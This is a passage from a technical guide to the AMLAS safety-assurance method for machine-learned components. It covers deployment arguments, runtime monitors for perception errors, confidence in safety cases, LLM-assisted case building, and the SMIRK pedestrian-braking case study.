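| 16 | Test the system in operational scenarios [EE] and record the results [FF] | Check the platform specification [EE] against the assumptions and write a validation report [FF] |
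| 17 | Complete the deployment argument [HH] | Write an integration test plan [GG], run the tests and record the results [HH] |
| 18 | None | Complete the deployment argument [JJ] |

The argument patterns differ too:

| What the engineers claim | Version 1 | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed component satisfies its allocated safety requirements | G6.1 | G6.1 |
| Differences between the planned and actual platform do not compromise safety | No separate claim | G6.2 |
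| Integration tests support the deployment | G6.2 | G6.3, with G6.5 and G6.6 |
| Any simulator represents the real system well enough | G6.5 | No separate claim |
| The component stays safe in operation | G6.3, with G6.6 and G6.7 | G6.4, on managing violated assumptions through life |
| The system detects the model's dangerous errors | G6.8 | No separate claim |
| The system responds acceptably to those errors | G6.9 | No separate claim |

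The rewrite covers hardware and software better. Hawkins and colleagues already required engineers to check that the computer suited the model, but their argument pattern had no claim about it. With G6.2, a reviewer can ask what happened when the car received a newer version of a software library. The test plan is another improvement, because the team has to state the expected results and explain why the tests are sufficient. Doing this before running the tests makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

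However, the 2025 pattern is less explicit about mistakes that the detector makes when every assumption is true. For example, the detector might miss a faded stop sign in good daylight with the planned camera and computer. G6.8 and G6.9 would require engineers to show that the car detects such errors and responds safely. G6.4 covers only violations of the deployment assumptions, and this error may not involve one.

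Paterson and colleagues require the wider system to recover when monitoring shows that the component is failing its safety requirements, but they state this only in the text, not as a claim in the pattern. The pattern also lists no evidence for G6.4. A team using the 2025 version could fill both gaps by keeping G6.8, G6.9 and the erroneous behaviour log from version 1.

### Planning for the detector's mistakes

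Engineers start the erroneous behaviour log with the failures they found in Stages 4 and 5, and may add more from integration tests. The log also covers bad inputs, such as a noisy camera image or one altered to fool the model. They then design the system to stay safe despite these errors.

In one of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian disappears briefly behind another object. Because people do not vanish, the system can ignore a gap of a few frames in its detections, but only if the detector had already picked up the pedestrian.

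In another example, a pedestrian detector has to be right 80% of the time. The system looks at several consecutive frames and accepts the result that appears in most of them. Hawkins and colleagues do not calculate how much this helps, so the following figures are not from AMLAS. With five frames and independent errors, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

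If errors in the five frames were independent, a majority vote would cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if the detector is always right or wrong in all five frames together, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the real figure is probably close to 80%. For example, if the frames share a single result 90% of the time and are independent otherwise, the majority is right about 81% of the time.

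Voting can also make a poor detector worse. If heavy fog reduces its accuracy to 40% per frame, a majority vote over five frames with independent errors will be right only 32% of the time.

Engineers could make the errors more independent by spacing out the frames, but five frames taken half a second apart span two seconds. If the car in the pedestrian study by Gauerhof and colleagues took the first frame 50 metres from the crossing, it would have 17 metres left when the vote was complete, less than the 25 metres it needs to stop.

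### Moving the detector to the car's computer

Paterson and colleagues assume that the stop-sign detector will run on exactly the computer the engineers planned for. The developers built the detector with TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, but the car's computer requires TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version for small devices.

The conversion quantises the detector's learned numbers, or weights, so that the car's computer stores them less precisely. This commonly means replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.123 becomes about 0.126. One such change hardly matters, but millions of weights change at once, so the detector may perform worse.

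The team therefore reruns the verification on the car's hardware to show that the detector is still good enough for SR1, SR2 and SR3. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also distinguishes the trained model from the deployed one.

Overall scores can hide changes in which signs the detector misses, so comparing them is not enough. Suppose the original detector found 960 of 1,000 signs and the converted one finds 955. It may have lost five signs, or it may have lost 30 and gained 25 others. In the second case, the list of known errors is out of date. Any formal proofs from Stage 5 also need repeating, because they apply to the original weights.

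A slow answer can also be as dangerous as a wrong one, since a car travelling at 72 km/h covers ten metres in half a second. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a control loop whose worst-case running time must stay within its limit in every scenario. They also warn that fetching sensor data over an external network may cause unacceptable delays.

### Testing the whole system

The operational scenarios in version 1 are sequences of events that the system may meet in use. For a car, they might include changing lanes on a motorway, crossing a roundabout and stopping at a red light. For a system that diagnoses retinal disease, they would follow patients' route through the clinic.

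Simulation is the easiest way to run many scenarios, but the team has to show that the simulator resembles the real environment. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a robot mapping its surroundings can behave very differently in a simulator and in a real room, partly because simulators often simulate laser reflections poorly. Hardware-in-the-loop testing reduces this problem by connecting real equipment, such as a car's computer, to a simulated road. Other effects, such as changes in friction as parts wear, may require testing the real vehicle on a track with experienced drivers.

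In a shadow deployment, the new system runs in its real environment while an established one stays in control. This could provide much of the data that Stage 5 lacked. For example, 100 cars on different routes could each drive 300 miles to cover the 30,000 miles needed to test for rare failures.

Nobody has labelled the signs along those routes, though. The team could check every place where the two systems disagree, but would still overlook the signs that both miss. Since the new detector does not control the car, the test also cannot show what would happen if the car acted on the detector's mistakes.

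### What the car can monitor

Online monitoring checks the component while it is operating. The car cannot simply calculate its miss rate, because it has no list of correct answers. It has to rely on indirect evidence:

| What the car checks | Example | What it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the environment | The light level is high enough | A faded sign in good light |
| Similarity to the training data | The image is not unusually dark or blurred | An error on an ordinary-looking image |
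| The model's confidence | The score for a detected sign is not too low | A mistake made with high confidence |
| Agreement with other sources | The map shows a sign that the detector did not report | A temporary sign that is missing from the map |

The first three checks come from version 1, and the fourth uses the redundancy that engineers considered in Stage 1.

When a check fails, the system needs a fallback. In an example from version 1, a self-driving car approved only for daylight hands control to a human driver when the light drops below a set level. The handover takes time, so the light limit should leave a margin. The car also needs another plan in case the driver does not respond. Paterson and colleagues also suggest switching to a different component or operating mode.

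Monitors for unfamiliar inputs have received the most research. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use road signs to explain why these monitors cannot catch every error. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car is designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. A third sign may be in the training data, but the model may not have learned it properly. A monitor that compares images with the training data is unlikely to catch this last kind of error.

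Some changes also happen too slowly to show up in a single image. A warehouse robot may lose its lighting in an instant, but the plants around a farm robot grow over weeks. A monitor can only detect such gradual changes by comparing large batches of images over time.

Hodge and colleagues warn that unfamiliar situations are not necessarily unsafe. A car may handle a new situation well, although its safety case cannot guarantee this. They also criticise researchers who treat a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%.

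### How well monitors work

Recent experiments suggest that monitors are still a weak safeguard. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a small YOLO network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. Another used simple properties such as brightness to look for unusual images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

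The test used 2,212 synthetic images. In this table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all the images, and the last column follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Permitted approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
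| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images the monitors accepted.

Some rejections of correct results were justified because the images came from outside the permitted approach, where the aircraft should not rely on the network even if its output is correct. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors would make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

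The monitor for unusual images was better at detecting images the team had deliberately degraded. In the heaviest artificial fog, it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the images that the network got right, so it was in effect detecting fog rather than errors. Such a monitor might suit an aircraft that lands only in clear weather, but the stop-sign detector has to work in fog.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) had more success by training a monitor on a detector's actual failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, to predict whether the detector has missed a person. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. With the monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that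 the monitor accepted. With three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs, it found only 65.1–65.5%.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its own results.

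Part of the gain on ordinary photographs may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is most likely to miss somebody, but a car cannot reject a busy street. At 30 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate could mean more than one false alarm every second, so the car would need to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. The monitor also requires a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

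To support G6.8, a team would need results like these for its own detector, including how many errors the monitor misses. It would also need to show that the car can cope with the false alarms.

### Tracking risk between journeys

Paterson and colleagues illustrate online monitoring with research on an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller steers. The main danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

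In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) first developed a method that runs during a journey and continually estimates the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. The calculation combines the latest camera image with the network's previous estimates and the aircraft's likely earlier position. If a monitor flags the image as unfamiliar, the calculation no longer treats it as good evidence of the aircraft's position. A low probability could prompt the system to intervene.

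Denney and Pai's later paper, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), describes a method for updating the risk assessment between journeys. The method starts with the safeguards that stand between a cause, such as hidden runway markings, and an accident. One safeguard disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. In an illustrative example, it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%.

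The operators then allow the aircraft to stray further before disengaging the network, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. Over the next ten taxi operations, they record four failures. Denney and Pai combine these results with the flight tests to get a new estimate:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71.4%.

They also raise their estimate of how often the markings are hidden. Together, the changes increase the probability of running off the runway by 49%, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, although the official risk category stays the same. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original figure. Even then, no accident may have happened to alert anyone. Safety specialists call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift.

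The 71.4% figure is probably too high. It counts the six operations without a failure as successes, but the example also assumes that the markings were hidden in only four of the ten operations. If the aircraft needed the safeguard only in those four, the safeguard failed every time. The estimate also includes flight tests from before the operators changed the rule. A team that monitors a stop-sign detector should count how often the car needed a safeguard, not how many journeys it made, and should keep results from before and after a change separate.

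### When the requirements go out of date

Paterson and colleagues use the term offline monitoring for checks on whether the safety requirements are still suitable. For example, the 80-metre distance in SR1 depends on the car's top speed. If the manufacturer raises that speed by 20%, the braking distance increases by 44%, and 80 metres may no longer be enough. An online monitor would not reveal this problem, because the detector would still satisfy SR1.

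Engineers have to look for such changes in the car's design, traffic laws, accident reports and the behaviour of other drivers. For example, using a system for diagnosing prostate cancer in hospital revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed. Paterson and colleagues list monitoring throughout a component's life as an open question for AMLAS and plan to extend the method to cover it.

### Deploying an updated model

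Both versions of AMLAS apply Stage 6 to the first deployment and to every update, with no simpler process for small changes. Even if only a software library changes, the team has to show that the new library version is compatible and that the detector still performs well enough on the car's computer.

A retrained detector also has to go through Stages 4 and 5 again. If the team retrained it because the environment had changed, Hodge and colleagues recommend returning to the system specification and updating the operating conditions and the safety case. The monitor may need retraining too, because a monitor that recognises errors from the old detector's internal values could be useless if the new detector's values mean something different.

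An update can also fix one failure and introduce another. Before releasing it, the team could run the new detector in shadow mode and examine every sign that the old detector finds but the new one misses.

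## How the six argument patterns join into one safety case

By the end of Stage 6, the stop-sign team has completed six argument patterns. They form one safety case because the top claim of each pattern has a set place in the wider argument:

| Pattern | Top claim | Where it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | G1.1 | The safety case for the whole car |
| 2. Safety requirements | G2.1 | Under G1.1, as the development branch |
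| 3. Data | G3.1 | Beside G2.2, at an assurance claim point on the data |
| 4. Learning | G4.1 | Beside G2.2, at an assurance claim point on the model |
| 5. Verification | G5.1 | Under G2.4 or G2.5, once for each ML safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | G6.1 | Under G1.1, as the deployment branch |

The stop-sign detector has two ML safety requirements, MLR1 and MLR2, so the team needs two copies of G5.1. If the team replaced MLR1 with separate limits on missed signs, false signs and position errors, it would need four copies, each with its own evidence.

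In the 2025 version, two claims in the data pattern are labelled G2.2 and G2.3, which the requirements pattern already uses. In version 1 they are G3.2 and G3.3. A team that copies the newer diagrams should restore the old labels, because otherwise "G2.2" could mean either that the model meets its requirements or that the data requirements are good enough.

### What the assurance claim points do

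The main line of argument runs from G1.1 through G2.1 and G2.2 to the test results under G5.1. The data and learning arguments are not on this line. Good training data cannot prove that a detector satisfies MLR1, but it gives a reviewer more reason to believe a good test result.

A simple calculation, which is not part of AMLAS, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an adequate detector always passes the test and an inadequate one has a one in ten chance of passing by luck. If the development records justify only a 50% belief that the detector is adequate, a pass raises that to

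0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

If the records justify a 90% belief, the same pass raises it to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 99%.

The chance that the team is about to install an inadequate detector falls from about 9% to 1%, with no change in the test.

Keeping the two kinds of support apart makes the main line short enough to follow. It also stops a team from offering a careful process in place of a passed test. But the main line may look complete even if nobody has finished G3.1, because a reader can follow it from top to bottom without reaching the data argument.

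Some data problems affect the test score as well as confidence. Wrong labels in the verification data, which G3.1 covers, changed the score in the Chinese eye-screening study. A team that finds such labels needs to recalculate the result under G5.5 and correct the data argument.

The 2020 forerunner by Picardi and colleagues had an assurance claim point on the operating environment, but the 2025 scoping pattern shows none there. Paterson and colleagues say that engineers may need to justify each document attached to G1.1, but they leave these arguments out to keep the diagram clear. A team that uses the diagram as a checklist could therefore forget to show that its description of the environment is complete.

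### One thread, from the top claim to a test result

To instantiate the patterns, the team first replaces the text in curly brackets. Paterson and colleagues suggest "The object detection component" for the first blank in G1.1 and "System and architecture report 2.04" for the system description. Version numbers matter because a test result applies only to the exact model the team tested.

The team then attaches the artefacts. The letters in the patterns show where each one goes, so [Z] next to a solution marks the place for the verification results. Where a pattern offers a choice, the team deletes the branch it doesn't use. For example, a team that relies on testing alone removes G5.4, the claim about formal verification.

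Next, the engineers write the justifications, which takes the most thought. Finally, they mark every claim that still lacks support as undeveloped.

The claims below lead to one test of MLR1. They follow the 2025 patterns in shortened form. Apart from the suggestions above, the documents and results are invented.

- G1.1: The object detection component satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 on the roads where the car will drive
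  - Context: System and architecture report 2.04 [C]
  - Assumption A1.1: The system safety process has identified the component's requirements
  - G2.1: The development of detector 3.2 satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3
    - Justification J2.1: Why the engineers translated these into MLR1 and MLR2
    - G2.2: Detector 3.2 satisfies MLR1 and MLR2
      - Assurance claim point on the data: G3.1
      - Assurance claim point on the model: G4.1
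      - G2.4: Detector 3.2 satisfies its performance requirement, MLR1
        - G5.1: Detector 3.2 satisfies MLR1
          - Justification J5.1: The team used testing alone because formal tools cannot yet handle a detector of this size
          - G5.2: The verification team worked independently of the developers
            - Solution: Verification data justification 4 [AA]
          - G5.3: Detector 3.2 satisfies MLR1 on verification set 4
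            - G5.5: The test results show that it does
              - Solution: Verification report 7 [Z], with a mean average precision of 0.93 against a minimum of 0.90
            - G5.6: The test computer is sufficiently like the car's computer (undeveloped)
            - G5.9: Verification set 4 is sufficient to test the intent of MLR1
              - Solution: Verification data justification 4 [AA]
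      - G2.5: Detector 3.2 satisfies its robustness requirement, MLR2 (undeveloped)
    - G2.3: MLR1 and MLR2 are a valid translation of SR1, SR2 and SR3 (undeveloped)
  - G6.1: The deployed component satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 (undeveloped)

The thread ends in a good result, but G1.1 does not yet follow from it because G2.3 and several other claims still lack support. The undeveloped marks show these gaps, and the team should keep the marks until it has the evidence.

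The patterns leave some gaps in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues leave G5.6 and G5.8 undeveloped in version 1, and the 2025 pattern attaches no evidence to either claim. The team could support G5.6 with the tests it reruns on the car's computer in Stage 6, but no later stage supplies evidence for G5.8. Version 1 also leaves most of G6.3, on safety in operation, to other guidance.

Marking a claim as undeveloped is better than leaving it out. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops a more numerical safety argument, but only for how a component classifies objects. It marks its claims about location, timing and tracking as undeveloped, so a stop-sign team that borrowed the argument would know at once that it had nothing to support SR3.

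### Complete diagrams with weak reasons

A team can fill every blank in the patterns and still have a poor safety case. For J2.1, it might write, "Mean average precision combines recall, precision and location accuracy, so MLR1 covers SR1, SR2 and SR3." This resembles Paterson and colleagues' reason for choosing the measure, but a detector that finds the sign in only 90% of frames can pass MLR1 and fail SR1. To write a useful justification, the team would have to calculate the missed and false detections at the confidence threshold the car uses, which would show that MLR1 is inadequate.

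*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes two kinds of template. Some, such as a standard will, need only a few details because a lawyer has already done the thinking. Others, such as a blank report in Microsoft Word, handle the routine parts and leave the thinking to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues believe safety cases for machine learning need something closer to the second kind, which they call scaffolding.

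AMLAS can also help reviewers find weak justifications without searching through a long report, because it puts justifications in separate boxes. It links each claim to an activity and a document. Paterson and colleagues say the templates by Bloomfield's team lack this link between the argument and the development work. However, AMLAS gives no test for whether a justification is good, so it depends on a competent reviewer who is willing to reject a completed diagram.

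In a January 2026 review, Lee and colleagues sort the arguments in AI safety cases into five types: demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative. Knowing an argument's type can help a reviewer decide what evidence to ask for. For instance, the claim that the detector copes with fog as well as a competent driver is comparative, so it needs results from drivers.

Lee and colleagues also warn that organisations use the same words differently, so "robustness claim" may mean different things to different teams. They propose software for building safety cases and a separate validator, which regulators or accredited outsiders would use to check the evidence. Separating the two jobs makes sense because people are unlikely to be the harshest critics of their own justifications.

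### Where counter-evidence goes

The AMLAS patterns have places for evidence that supports a claim but none for evidence against it. Safety specialists call a reason to reject or doubt a claim a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The stop-sign thread could face both kinds:

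| Finding | Kind of defeater | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected labels, the mean average precision is 0.88 | Rebutting | G5.5 |
| A video shows the detector missing a faded sign in every frame | Rebutting | G2.1 |
| Some signs in the verification set also appear in the training set | Undercutting | G5.3 |
| The car's computer rounds numbers differently from the test computer | Undercutting | G5.6 |

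Under AMLAS, the team would return to an earlier stage after such findings. If it fixed the problem, the finished argument would show only the successful result. A reviewer would have to look through the logs to learn that the detector had once failed on faded signs, and might not think to check whether the fix worked on other worn signs.

Bloomfield and colleagues include the doubts in the argument. They start with a claim and the confidence the evidence seems to justify, then list the sources of doubt beside the claim. Engineers deal with each doubt by adding evidence, changing the argument or explaining why the doubt does not apply. They must justify the resulting confidence in a separate claim.

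Their report lists 18 defeaters for a machine-learned sensor, with possible remedies. Many would be useful questions for an AMLAS review, such as whether the trials left out critical situations and whether the metrics measure safety at all. The report calls for further research on two of them: the lack of proven models for estimating a sensor's reliability, and the difficulty of combining different performance metrics. The team held two workshops to help find defeaters, but had not yet applied the templates to a specific autonomous vehicle.

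*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and asks engineers to construct counterclaims and whole counter-cases. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The finished case records the defeaters and the responses to them.

AMLAS users could do the same without changing the six stages. *OntoGSN* (2025), a machine-readable form of the third version of GSN, includes extensions for confidence arguments and for dialectic (recording challenges and replies). Finding the right challenges is harder, because a list would include a case like the stop sign on the back of a lorry only if somebody had already thought of it.

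### How much confidence is enough

The patterns use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" without defining how much evidence they require, and include no rule for combining the parts. If the learning argument is weak and the test results are strong, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about G2.2.

Multiplying probabilities does not solve this. Suppose that G1.1 depends on ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95%, and if no two of them can be false at once, it is 50%. The chance therefore depends mostly on how the claims are related, which a GSN diagram does not show.

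*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of GSN. Its symbols are clear, but their meaning remains largely informal, including how to treat conflicting evidence and how to combine supports that depend on each other.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a more specific way to combine evidence about a sensor. Evidence about its development provides a prior belief, which results from trials update, much as in the calculation for the two assurance claim points. But they say this step is technically challenging to justify and that the "calculus of confidence" is still a research topic. In many cases, they expect engineers to judge in words whether any significant doubts remain.

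That was in 2021, and the problem is still open. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in these arguments and identify several extensions to conventional methods. They say that combining these may partly close the gaps. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) deals with confidence that changes after deployment. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so it can distinguish a claim with mixed evidence from one with hardly any.

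AMLAS has good reason not to set a single threshold, since acceptable risk differs between systems. A precise figure for G1.1 could also mislead if most of its inputs were guesses. The team still needs to set a standard, though. It can fix the confidence level for each statistical test in advance and write down what would make it reject each of the other claims.

### Tools for building the argument

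Writing a safety case by hand takes a long time. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a safety case for air-traffic control that may exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 documents.

Several tools can help build a safety case. *SafeDSE* (2026) describes two of them. AdvoCATE fills in argument patterns from structured data and checks the structure of the result. Resolute supports claims by analysing a model of the system's architecture, so the evidence can change when the design does. SafeDSE itself selects a design, produces an argument for it and backs each claim about deployment with an independent check, but engineers still have to search for defeaters.

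York has offered its own AMLAS tool since 2022, but there appears to be no published evaluation of how well any tool or language model fills in the AMLAS patterns. Paterson and colleagues list practical toolsets as future work.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Odu and colleagues, who translated six other argument patterns into lists of rules and asked two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, to complete them. One pattern, for a system that diagnoses eye disease, served as a worked example in some of the prompts. The other five covered an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an underwater robot, a drug infusion pump and a messaging server. The models produced 320 safety or security cases, which the team compared with cases written by people.

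This table shows how similar GPT-4o's text was in meaning to the human version, where 1 is a perfect match:

| System | Pattern only | Pattern and facts about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Underwater robot | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Infusion pump | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Messaging server | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In the first row, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 without receiving any facts about the collision-avoidance system. The models may have known something about the system from their training, and much of a completed pattern is fixed text that anyone can copy. The scores do not measure whether the evidence supports the claims.

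The models also performed poorly when a pattern required several copies of a claim, and sometimes produced the same goal more than once. This would matter in AMLAS, where each ML safety requirement needs its own G5.1. Odu and colleagues recommend that people and language models share the work.

Both language models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer structural mistakes. Current models could also help with reviewing, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers. A stop-sign team could reasonably let a model copy document numbers into the patterns and look for missing boxes. But if nobody has compared the test computer with the car's computer, the right entry under G5.6 is "undeveloped", and a model that writes a convincing paragraph there makes the safety case worse.

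## Automotive application: a pedestrian emergency braking system

SMIRK is a working program that brakes automatically for pedestrians, although it drives only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK's machine-learned component. SMIRK has real test results, whereas parts of the stop-sign detector's safety case had to rely on invented ones because nobody has built the detector.

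The team came from the research institute RISE, Lund University and four Swedish engineering companies. It believes this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people outside York. It published the code and 185 GB of labelled images so that outsiders can check the argument against the evidence.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and a short program calculates how long the car would take to hit each one if both kept moving as they are. If the answer is less than four seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image:

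1. A pedestrian detector, a small YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian.
2. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
3. Hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
4. If the overall confidence is high enough, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The safety case covers the steps between the radar's alarm and the brake signal. SMIRK cannot steer, and the driver remains in charge of the car.

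The team deliberately chose a very simple operational design domain, the set of conditions in which SMIRK should work. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with clear markings and open fields on either side. It is always a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

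### Requirements

SMIRK's one system safety requirement is that it must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking" (braking for something else). The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but also the easier one to control, because the driver can still brake but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

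The team turned these hazards into two general ML safety requirements. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. More specific requirements follow:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy |
| Misses | Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres |
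| False detections | Make no more than 0.1 per 100 images within 80 metres |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of five-image sequences, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once |
| Position | Place pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres |
| Speed | Process at least ten images per second |
| Robustness | Within 50 metres, work throughout the operational design domain, whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose |

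At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which probably explains the 80-metre limit. The team checked the four-second threshold against braking distances, but it adapted most requirements from the pedestrian study by Gauerhof and colleagues and took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Testing confirmed that SMIRK could reach 93%, but did not show that 93% is safe enough.

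To validate the requirements, the team held a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which people study a document separately and then compare their findings. The reviewers noticed that the requirements didn't cover SMIRK's ability to handle pedestrians of different sizes and appearances, so the team added one requirement for size and another for appearance.

### Eight people and five shapes

All the data came from ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team used eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and wrote 616 scenarios for each, varying the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance from the car. They also wrote 20 scenarios for each of five geometric shapes, to represent objects that should not make the car brake. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

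| Data set | Human figures | Shapes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder | 27,843 in the part (about a fifth) held back from training |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

Each figure appeared in only one data set, which was a good decision because the detector could not pass by memorising a particular person. Engineers from Infotiv, one of the companies, led the verification and had no part in developing the model.

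But the verification set has more than 200,000 images of only three different people, so it covers many pedestrian positions but very little variation in appearance. The three data sets also share the same scripts and scenery, so the independent testers would not have noticed a weakness that doesn't show up in the simulator.

### Test results

The team tested the pedestrian detector by itself and together with the anomaly detector:

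| Measure | Limit | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with anomaly detector | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
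| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error in either data set was under 13 centimetres. In the system tests, the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, with or without the anomaly detector. Borg and colleagues conclude that it does, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. On the verification data, the pedestrian detector alone makes too many false detections, and adding the anomaly detector causes too many repeated misses.

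The first row understates SMIRK's performance because the team divided the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK found about 98% of the pedestrians within 80 metres in the verification data.

The false detection rate is misleadingly low because about 97% of the internal test images contain a pedestrian, which leaves few chances to mistake another shape for one. Only about 4,100 of the images have no pedestrian. The detector alone made 444 false detections within 80 metres, nearly all of them cones and spheres, so it was wrong on roughly one in ten of the images without a pedestrian. This figure is more useful because SMIRK uses the camera only when something is already in the car's way.

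### The anomaly detector

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned from the development images, so it should reconstruct a pedestrian well and an unfamiliar object badly. If the mean squared error of the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This seemed promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone takes up so little of the image that it hardly changed the reconstruction error. The final version uses only the part of the image inside the detected box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. It still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than ten metres away.

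The anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape in the internal test and verification data, but in the verification data it also rejected 2,762 images in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found a person. Images of the construction worker account for 2,546 of these, probably because none of the people in the development data wore similar clothes. Within 50 metres, SMIRK with the anomaly detector on missed the worker about ten times as often as the child, although Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group.

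Even a few of these rejections could matter, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". After rejecting an object, it will not brake for that object, whatever later images show. A single rejection just before braking should begin could therefore leave the worker unprotected for the rest of the approach. However, SMIRK braked in all four scripted system tests with the worker.

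The anomaly detector first appears in the safety argument under the ML safety requirements. The requirement to reject unfamiliar inputs has its own claim, which the team supports with the design of the "safety cage", made up of the anomaly detector and the rules. The rejection results would be stronger evidence, because a design may not work as intended.

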